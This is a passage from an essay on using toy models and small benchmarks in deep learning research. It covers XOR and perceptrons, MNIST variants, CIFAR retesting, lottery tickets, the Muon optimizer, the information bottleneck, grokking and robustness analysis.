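Solvability matters less to someone who wants to compare architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, lists four criteria for tasks meant for this purpose. The tasks must not be shallow, should test what a network can work out internally without writing down intermediate steps, should not depend on generalizing to longer inputs than those seen in training, and should involve skills of practical use. The first criterion excludes copying and simple lookup, which are among the easiest tasks to analyse. It suits his purpose because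 a task that any small network can solve cannot show that one architecture is better than another. A theorist deriving the length of a plateau has good reason to ignore this criterion.

One of his tasks lists, in scrambled order, which item follows which, and asks for the item k steps after a given one. Training mixes all values of k up to a maximum, so that networks can learn short chains before long ones. Without the easier examples, success depends heavily on luck, so comparing two architectures takes many more seeds. But web text may not contain enough two-step problems to help large models in the same way, so adding them to the toy task may make it less realistic.

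### Writing the prediction down first

The synthetic tasks pointed to an improvement that Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer, which adds to each token's activations a weighted sum of the activations of that token and the three before it. In these tasks, Canon layers let transformers follow chains two to four times as long. In ordinary training with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gain was not clearly visible, partly because changing the random seed could shift benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percent.

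Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, then tested the idea in larger networks, with up to 8 billion weights, trained on one to two trillion tokens. In all four settings for transformers, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At the largest size, networks with Canon layers needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One such run costs roughly $100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much as a run on the toy tasks, so he varied the learning rate and did not repeat seeds.

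Six of the seven toy findings Allen-Zhu lists also appeared in the large networks. The seventh was that linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size, learn multi-step lookup more slowly than transformers. The large runs could not test this because almost every network scored close to chance even on two-step questions. The largest transformers got about half right, while guessing would get a third. Allen-Zhu concludes that the large experiment was not sensitive enough, and recommends synthetic tasks for comparing architectures on such skills.

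I think he is right about Canon layers, because a larger experiment revealed the difference that the smaller one had missed. The same reasoning is less safe for multi-step lookup. If we attribute every null result to an insensitive experiment, no result from a large network could refute the toy model. The prediction would need to be one that could fail, for example that transformers will learn faster than linear models once someone adds a stated number of two-step examples to the web text.

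It is also hard to check that every prediction preceded the results from the larger runs. The 2025 paper does not report one of the seven findings, about a component called an output gate, and its current version already mentions preliminary results from those runs. A dated list of predictions, with the network size and amount of training at which each effect should appear, would have taken little effort and removed the doubt.

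## XOR, MNIST and CIFAR as standard test systems

Allen-Zhu built his own tasks to compare architectures. Most researchers avoid this work by using a task that is already common. The XOR function, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 became standard this way. They were small, free and easy to load, and each new user added to the published results.

In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) compares MNIST's role in deep learning to the fruit fly's in genetics. Geneticists could test many ideas quickly on fruit flies because the fly's life cycle lasts only days. Similarly, a good MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute to train. According to Greydanus, several innovations began as MNIST experiments, including the optimizer Adam, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and two kinds of network that generate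 images. He also lists convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, but the paper he cites for them used handwritten zip codes and appeared in 1989, nine years before MNIST.

The comparison is right about speed and accumulated knowledge. Even a simple linear classifier reaches 94 percent accuracy on MNIST, so a newcomer whose network reaches 90 percent can be fairly sure the code has a bug.

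Comparing MNIST to the fruit fly is misleading in other ways. A fly is a whole organism that shares ancestors with humans, but MNIST is only a dataset, so two "MNIST results" may come from very different networks. Researchers also treat MNIST and CIFAR-10 as contests, keeping whichever method does best on a fixed set of test images, so scores could rise because people have tuned their methods to those particular images.

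### Why one threshold unit cannot compute XOR

XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

1. 0 ≤ θ, because the input (0, 0) must give 0.
2. w₁ > θ, because (1, 0) must give 1.
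3. w₂ > θ, because (0, 1) must give 1.
4. w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, because (1, 1) must give 0.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth.

A network with two hidden units can compute XOR. Both units add the inputs, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and so computes OR, while the other has a threshold of 1.5 and computes AND. The output unit subtracts AND from OR and has a threshold of 0.5.

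| Input | OR | AND | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) solve XOR with one hidden unit, which computes AND, by also connecting the inputs directly to the output. They explain that a network without hidden units cannot compute XOR because it maps similar inputs to similar outputs, and XOR requires the same output for inputs that differ in both positions. If the data included the AND of the two inputs as a third input, a single threshold unit would be enough.

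XOR has only four possible inputs, and a network normally trains on all of them. Researchers can therefore use XOR to test whether a training method uses hidden units, but not whether the network generalizes.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron that Minsky and Papert studied in *Perceptrons* (1969) is more capable than a single threshold unit. It first computes many simple yes-or-no features of a picture, then compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. Minsky and Papert restricted what each feature can depend on, for example to points within a fixed diameter, and proved that no perceptron with this restriction can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

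The proof is similar to the one for XOR. It uses a disconnected figure whose two ends are too far apart for any feature to cover both. Changing either end alone connects the figure, but changing both leaves it disconnected. Let s be the weighted sum minus the threshold for the original figure, and let a and b be the amounts added by changing the left and right ends. To classify the original figure and the two with one end changed correctly, the perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + a > 0 and s + b > 0. Since s ≤ 0 and s + b > 0, b must be positive, so s + a + b > 0. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the figure with both ends changed as connected.

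Minsky and Papert wanted to begin a general theory of parallel computation with the simplest machines that could do something nontrivial. They wrote that they were not proposing perceptrons as models of how brains compute. Their theorems are counterexamples to claims about restricted perceptrons and do not apply to networks without the restriction.

Many readers took Minsky and Papert's book as a verdict on neural networks in general. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts the proof that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR with the popular belief that neural networks in general cannot. Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a network with enough hidden units can support any mapping, but there was no good way to train those units. Rumelhart and colleagues offered backpropagation, which computes the gradient for hidden weights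 by passing error signals backwards through the network.

Minsky and Papert did encourage the pessimistic reading. The lecture notes describe them as strongly sceptical that anyone could train multilayer networks, and in a 1971 report they wrote that they believed one kind of multilayer network could do little more than a simple perceptron. Later work refuted this conjecture. Historians disagree about how far the book caused the decline of neural network research in the 1970s. Papert (1988) remarked that the standard history casts him in a romantic story that sounds like a fairy tale.

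### Too easy to tell methods apart

MNIST, which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10, the dataset in the random-label experiment, contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers have also used MNIST to study how networks learn, for example by inducing delayed generalization on it. Both datasets still serve as benchmarks, for example in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026).

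The usual complaint about MNIST is that it is too easy. By 2012, the best networks had exceeded 99.7 percent accuracy, which leaves fewer than 30 errors on the test set. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point means classifying ten more images correctly.

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, offered a replacement with 70,000 pictures of clothing, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando. The format is the same as MNIST's, so a researcher only has to change the address from which the program loads the data. They tested many standard classifiers on both datasets, including these:

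| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 92.9% | 83.9% |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 97.3% | 89.7% |

Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, but it does not separate these methods much better. The gap between the linear and nonlinear machines grows only from 4.4 points on MNIST to 5.8 on Fashion-MNIST. The linear machine makes 2.6 times as many errors as the nonlinear one on MNIST, but only 1.6 times as many on Fashion-MNIST.

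Greydanus designed MNIST-1D so that different methods would get clearly different scores. He drew ten one-dimensional curves of 12 points each, shaped to resemble the digits. A short program pads each curve with extra points, shifts and stretches it at random, adds noise and a slope, and reduces the result to 40 numbers. The standard version has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Because a program generates the data, researchers can change the noise and the size of the shifts independently, which is impossible with a fixed collection of scanned digits.

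| Dataset | Linear classifier | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% | 96% |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% | about 30% |

In the shuffled version, Greydanus rearranged the 40 positions in the same way for every example, which destroys the local shapes but keeps all the information. The convolutional network loses its lead, so its advantage on the normal version comes from its built-in assumption that neighbouring points are related.

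A method can still be fitted too closely to MNIST-1D. Greydanus trained a small network to serve as a classifier's activation function, and on MNIST-1D it clearly beat ReLU and other standard choices. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, its final test loss was only average, though it was still good at lowering the training loss early on, which is what he had trained it to do. Researchers still compare architectures on MNIST-1D, as in *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026).

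### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether years of competition had made the published scores meaningless. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and hired online workers to check them.

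Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network (PyramidNet) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
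| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

The drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about one point. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. If researchers had overfitted their models to the old test images, accuracy on the new images should have levelled off as scores on the old ones rose. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their new candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

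"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also describes better models as more robust, but this depends on the measure. The best network lost the fewest accuracy points on the new CIFAR-10 test images, yet its error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, a factor of 2.8. The error rate of the random-features method rose by a factor of 1.9. When two models were compared, the one that was more accurate on the old images was nearly always more accurate on the new ones. The experiment supports using CIFAR-10 to rank image classifiers, but it does not test whether the ranking would hold for a very different kind of data.

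### Lottery tickets: a claim that had to be weakened

Engineers can often remove most of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the small networks that remain were thought hard to train from scratch. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which implies that some of these networks can train well from the right initial weights. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) defines the hypothesis using a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying the initial weights θ_init by m deletes every weight whose entry is zero. Under the hypothesis, some mask deletes most of the network and leaves a "winning ticket", a subnetwork that can be trained to the accuracy of the whole.

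Frankle and Carbin searched for such masks by repeating a simple procedure:

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the smallest remaining weights.
3. Rewind the others to their initial values and train again.

Small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 contained subnetworks that performed as well as the original network when trained from their initial weights. Such subnetworks were harder to find in deeper networks, even on CIFAR-10. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports more than 600 training runs with deep networks on ImageNet, which gave no evidence that such subnetworks exist at initialization. Rewinding the weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their initial values, produced subnetworks that outperformed the original networks.

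The failure may have more to do with unstable training than with size. Two copies of a network can start from the same weights but see the data in different orders. If the loss stays low along the straight line between their final weights, the copies are linearly mode-connected, and the order of the data made little difference to where they ended up. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) could rewind large networks all the way to initialization when they used a training method that was stable in this sense. However, their experiments also suggest that winning tickets return to the region of weight space that the full network had already found. If so, researchers have to train the full network before they can find the tickets, which makes the hypothesis much less useful for saving compute.

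Greydanus used MNIST-1D to study what the mask, the choice of which weights to keep, contributes to a lottery ticket. He deleted 92 percent of a network's weights and found that those left in the first layer were adjacent more often than chance would predict. The remaining network, the ticket, still beat the full network when he reversed every signal from left to right, but shuffling the positions hurt it much more. It also beat the full network after he gave it new random weights, contrary to Frankle and Carbin's results. In his network, at least, part of the benefit came from the pattern of connections rather than from lucky initial weights. The study took two days, and he proposed checking large networks for the same pattern.

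A later variant of the procedure restarts only the learning rate schedule and does not rewind the weights. Engineers can therefore use the pruning method without accepting the original claim about initialization.

### Muon: from speed contests to large language models

Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024. It did well in contests for the fastest training of a network to a fixed accuracy on CIFAR-10, or of a small language model to a fixed loss. In 2025, developers began using it to train large language models.

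Muon changes how each table of weights moves. The gradient of such a table, G, can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient points along each direction. Muon discards S and moves the weights along UVᵀ. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights a hundred times further along the first direction than along the second, whereas Muon moves them equally far along both. In practice G is a running average of recent gradients, as in Adam.

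Finding U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeated multiplication. The simplest version first scales G so that no singular value exceeds one, and then repeats

X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

This turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four rounds. Muon uses a faster variant.

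A team at Moonshot AI adapted the method to large models. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that the team added the weight decay used in AdamW and adjusted the size of the updates for each table of weights. The size adjustment is needed because a table with m rows and n columns gets updates with a typical entry of 1/√max(m, n), which is 0.1 for a 100 by 100 table but only 0.01 for a 10,000 by 10,000 table. Multiplying the update by √max(m, n) removes this dependence on size. Weight decay probably matters more in long runs, because Muon's updates do not shrink as the gradient does, so the weights can keep growing.

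With these changes, the team trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a language model with 16 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The team concluded that Muon could replace AdamW for large-scale training. *MuonAll* also describes a study of models with up to about 4 billion weights, in which Muon reached a given loss sooner than AdamW on the same hardware and, for the same training time, needed fewer tokens to reach it. But when the Moonshot team fine-tuned an existing public model, Muon was only about as good as AdamW.

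Muon also has an overhead in large runs that doesn't appear in small contests. It needs whole tables of weights to compute its updates, but engineers split a very large model across many processors. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate that Muon would add only 0.5 percent to the computation of a training run like that of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. The estimate assumes that no processor repeats another's work, but the existing implementation could not avoid such repetition.

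Theorists have since gone back to toy models to explain why Muon works. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives Muon's advantage over SGD in a simple memory task, then trains language models with about 100 million weights on up to 10 billion tokens. As the amount of data grew, the loss again fell faster with Muon than with SGD. This is good evidence that the two optimizers differ, but it leaves open the more practical comparison with AdamW.

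Changing the optimizer can also make older toy results unreliable. For plain gradient descent on a loss of λx²/2, each update multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. At λ = 2/η, x jumps to −x, so each update reverses the previous one and the loss stays the same. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained with Muon still reach a point where updates leave the loss unchanged, but that this no longer coincides with the updates reversing direction.

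### What to cite these systems for today

Results on CIFAR-10 can serve as counterexamples, as in the random-label experiment. If one image classifier is clearly more accurate than another on CIFAR-10, by more than the variation between random seeds, that is also good evidence that it will do better on similar photographs. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy is a much less reliable guide to how accurate it will be on them, since accuracy fell by several points on images collected in nearly the same way.

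Success on small images justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish a claim about large language models. Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone could not have shown that Muon would need different update sizes for different weight matrices, or how much overhead would come from spreading it over thousands of processors. Finding no difference between methods on MNIST is even weaker evidence, because methods that differ greatly can all score above 99 percent.

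A citation should name the network and optimizer as well as the dataset. The claim "Lottery tickets exist on CIFAR-10" was true of Frankle and Carbin's small networks, but deeper networks trained on the same dataset needed late rewinding or different training settings.

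## Checking whether a result is an artifact of the simplified setup

Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets turned out to depend on training settings that were not part of the original claim. An artifact is a worse case of the same problem: the simplified setup or the measurement produces the result, and the target does not show it. Researchers can often find the cause by experimenting on the toy model itself:

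1. List everything the setup does that the target does not, including how the researcher measures the result.
2. Change one item at a time and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Note whether the result disappears, changes or stays the same.
4. For each item that matters, find out which setting the target uses.

The fourth step is easy to forget. A result that appears only with Adam is no artifact if developers train the target with Adam.

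| Suspect | Change to try |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Replace a function that levels off, such as tanh, with ReLU |
| Measuring instrument | Change its resolution, or use a second method |
| Initialization scale | Multiply the initial weights by several constants, including 1 |
| Numerical precision | Compute the loss with 64-bit numbers |
| Tiny or uniform dataset | Add examples, or encode the inputs differently |
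| Lucky seed | Repeat the run and report every outcome |

Changing one item at a time can miss the cause of a result when either of two features is enough to produce it. Removing one of them changes nothing, so the researcher has to remove both. Repeating a run with new seeds rules out only luck, because all the runs share the other five items.

### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the activity T of a layer reveals about the input X:

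I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before T is known, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(X) is 12 bits. According to the information bottleneck theory of Naftali Tishby and his collaborators, a good layer keeps the information needed to predict the answer Y and discards the rest of the input.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) looked for this in small tanh networks. Each input was 12 bits, the answer was yes or no, and the hidden layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. To calculate the mutual information, they divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in the same bin as identical. They trained 50 networks with different initial weights and training examples.

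All 50 networks followed similar paths. For a few hundred passes through the data, their layers gained information about the answer. Over thousands more passes, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss the compression phase and attributed it to the random noise in SGD. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, but said it should be verified on larger problems. On MNIST, they checked that the gradients became noisy but did not measure the information in the layers.

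### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger tanh and ReLU networks trained on MNIST also differed in this way under a different method of estimating information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same contrast between soft-sign, which levels off at both ends, and soft-plus, which levels off at only one.

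Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a network of three neurons. The input x comes from a bell curve with standard deviation one, and the hidden neuron outputs tanh(wx), which the researcher sorts into 30 bins. Their formula gives these values:

| Weight w | Outputs in the two outermost bins | Information about x after binning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
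| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

With a large weight, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so an output's bin shows little more than the sign of x. The exact output would still identify x, because tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs. A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore seem to gain information and then lose it, even though it has lost none. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, and the outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

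The theory's other claims did no better. The tanh networks compressed about as much when trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the sampling noise of SGD. Deep linear networks generalized without compressing. When some inputs were irrelevant to the answer, networks did discard the information about them, but while fitting the data rather than in a later phase.

In the five-step argument from toy to target, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had a repeatable result, the compression phase, but attributed it to the wrong feature. It was caused by tanh levelling off, which doesn't happen in networks that use ReLU.

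### What remained of the compression phase

The original researchers replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information incorrectly. The objection has some merit, because for the ReLU networks Saxe and colleagues had divided the range up to the largest activation reached during training into 100 bins. Small activations early in training then share a few bins, so the estimate can rise just because the activations grow. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses estimators that adjust to each layer's activity, and reports compression even in networks whose activation function doesn't level off. It also found that only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization.

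*Information Bottleneck* (2021) rounds every value inside the network itself, which makes it possible to calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. Any loss of information is real, because the rounding is part of the network's computation. Whether the hidden layers compressed information still depended on the activation function.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the apparent changes in information came from the width of the bins used to measure it. In the original tanh networks, the true mutual information between each layer and the 4,096 inputs stays at 12 bits throughout training, except for rare values of the weights. When the researchers made the bins narrower, the measured values approached 12 bits.

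They then added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes mutual information meaningful, and developed an estimator with a proven error bound. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly changed the number of errors (51 compared with 50). In some noisy networks, the mutual information did fall during training. Whether or not it fell, the mutual information tracked how tightly the network clustered inputs of the same class. The binned measure tracked the same clustering in networks without noise.

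The old experiments had therefore detected a real effect, clustering, but misnamed it. Clustering still appeared when measured differently, but this did not show that it was connected with generalization, and Goldfeld and colleagues found new evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related. In a larger network with noisy layers, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary between layers.

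### Grokking and the algorithm behind it

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it on small tables of arithmetic. In their best-known example, a transformer was trained on half of the problems in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within a thousand steps. Test accuracy barely improved for about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Generalization took more steps when the training set was smaller.

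Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a transformer learns in a similar task, addition modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network turns each number a into an angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers by the usual identity:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

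A matching identity gives the sine. The score for each possible answer c is the sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over a few values of k. The right answer scores 1 for each k, and sums that wrap around need no special handling because angles repeat after a full turn. One value of k is not enough in practice, because with k = 1 the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. If the network adds k = 20 and k = 45, that number scores 0.64 in total, while the right answer scores 3.

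The network developed its algorithm gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized, so the jump was a misleading sign of when the network began to learn the rule. Researchers disagree about whether differently trained networks all learn the same algorithm.

### Initialization and data

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. As the norm increases, the training loss typically falls and then stays low, forming an L, while the test loss falls and then rises, forming a U. A network that starts with very large weights can fit the training data without changing them much, but it generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk them to where the test loss is lowest. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language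 and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

Standard MNIST training shows no such delay. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) induces one by reducing the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant greater than one. It also counts a network as generalizing at 60 percent accuracy rather than the usual 95. *Grokfast* (2024) uses initial weights eight times the normal size and trains for 100,000 steps. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists a scale of 6 for its grokking runs on MNIST and 1 for the others. Its network has three layers and no bias terms, so multiplying every weight by 6 multiplies the output by 6³, or 216. An output scale this large tends to make a network lazy, as in the earlier experiment with 200 neurons.

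*A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) also reports that grokking on MNIST disappears with the default initialization. But the run with large weights used Adam, while the run with default weights used SGD with a learning rate twenty times higher. Because the initialization, optimizer and learning rate all changed, this comparison alone cannot show which one removed the delay.

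Whether grokking appears can also depend on how the data is encoded. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied addition modulo 113 with the usual encoding, which gives the network 113 inputs for each number, all zero except one. When they instead gave each number a random 14-bit code, training and test accuracy rose together, without the delay that characterizes grokking. The longer encoding had made the examples easier to memorize. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) induced grokking by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information. They also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons, so the delay does not require a neural network.

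### Rounding errors

Classifiers give each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct logit exceeds the combined others by a margin m, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L = ln(1 + e^(−m))

32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so adding anything below roughly 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once m exceeds about 16.6, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct class. The threshold is about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16 and 36.7 with 64-bit numbers.

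Prieto and colleagues found that these errors stop grokking. Without weight decay, networks trained on somewhat larger shares of the addition table began to generalize but stopped when the errors set in, which happened sooner with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. Setting the gradient for the correct class to zero by hand had a very similar effect. They also replaced softmax with StableMax, which grows linearly where softmax grows exponentially. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. This is evidence that grokking doesn't always require the weights to shrink.

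The delay has a different cause in their account. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can reduce its loss by multiplying all its logits by a constant. With two classes and a margin of 5, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.000045 without changing a single prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network fits its training data, much of the gradient points in this useless direction, which is often the direction of the weights θ themselves. They removed that part of the gradient g:

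g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

With this change, the networks generalized without first overfitting. *Towards Understanding Grokking* and *Grokfast* both observed the delay on MNIST with squared error, which involves no softmax. This is further evidence that rounding does not cause the delay.

StableMax is an imperfect test of rounding because it also changes the loss function. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by rewriting the standard formula so that the computer never adds the small term to 1 before it computes the gradient. The loss is mathematically the same, and only the rounding changes. With the rewritten formula, networks trained on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and 32-bit numbers still grokked, did so faster, and averaged 100 percent test accuracy instead of 94.3. On a harder arithmetic task without weight decay,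 test accuracy rose to 61 percent and then fell to 23 with the standard formula, but kept rising to 85 with the rewritten one.

### Slingshots

That collapse came from a sudden spike in the loss. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) had found that networks without explicit regularization alternate between stable and unstable training, and that they grokked almost only when these "slingshots" began. This suggested that the spikes cause generalization. However, Nanda and colleagues saw many one-layer networks trained with weight decay grok without spikes, and they could cause spikes by calculating the loss at lower numerical precision.

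*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to rounding. Using 64-bit numbers for the loss alone removed them. As the gradients almost vanish, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, shrinks too. When a few examples fall back below the rounding threshold, their gradients suddenly return, and Adam divides them by a tiny √v. In one run, the typical update jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, enough to make the network's predictions almost random.

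The spikes are therefore an artifact of arithmetic, but they are not always harmful. In division modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy rose a step with each spike. Barron and colleagues suggest that in networks with a normalization layer before the output, a spike enlarges the weights and so reduces the effective size of later updates, much as lowering the learning rate would.

| Part of the phenomenon | What removes it | Probable source |
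|---|---|---|
| Long delay before generalization | More data, a compact encoding, or removing the gradient along the weights | Settings that make memorizing easy |
| Generalization stopping without weight decay | StableMax or the corrected formula | Rounding, once the logits are large |
| Loss spikes | A 64-bit loss or the corrected formula | Rounding combined with Adam |

### When an unusual setting is still informative

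Earman's rule dismisses effects that disappear along with the idealizations, so it implies that delayed generalization on MNIST is not a genuine effect. Earman's rule is right about the delay, since nobody should expect an ordinary digit classifier to stay at poor test accuracy for thousands of steps and then improve. But an extreme setting can also separate processes that normally overlap. If a network memorizes examples and learns the underlying rule at about the same time, researchers cannot distinguish the two processes from its accuracy curves. Making memorization very easy separates them, and researchers can then study each one and look for it in ordinary networks.

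Researchers testing whether a result holds outside a toy model have to look for the mechanism itself, since the visible symptom may be missing. Liu, Cao and colleagues did this for rounding by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in small batches. After a million steps, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero. No spikes appeared, because the remaining examples kept Adam's averages from collapsing. But the logits grew rapidly, and removing the drift that rounding causes in the last layer made them grow much more slowly.

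In a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were highly predictable, such as parts of "example.org". The effect of precision on the logits was the reverse of what the smaller tasks suggested. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit one. Liu, Cao and colleagues think this happened because the logits also grow when some words are far more common than others, and rounding partly counteracts that growth.

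The error found in the toy experiments also occurs in a language model, but there it has the opposite effect. Its practical importance is also uncertain, because Barron and colleagues consider such extreme margins uncommon in standard large-scale training. To test whether the delay itself is an artifact of the simplified setup, one can track memorization and rule learning separately in a network trained with ordinary settings, where accuracy alone would show nothing unusual.

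## Checking a result across a family of toy models

The tests for artifacts in the last section change one feature of a single toy model at a time. Another approach is to build several toy models that simplify the target in different ways and check whether they all show the same result. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. It depends on the models agreeing on the result, unlike multiple-models idealization, where scientists keep contradictory models for different purposes.

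### Independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave the method its classic defence. Even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, so its result may depend on them rather than on anything essential. Levins therefore proposed that biologists treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but differ in their simplifications. Levins called a result that appears in all of them a robust theorem, and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The phrase echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, according to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*.

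One of Levins's examples is the claim that species evolve broader niches in uncertain environments. His first model has two distinct habitats. His second has a continuous range of environments, over which a population spreads a fixed total fitness, C. If environment s occurs with frequency P(s) and conditions vary over time, the best spread is W(s) = C·P(s), so more varied conditions favour a broader niche. Both models ignored genetics and relied on arguments about optimality, so Levins added a third model, with one gene in two variants, and it supported the same conclusion.

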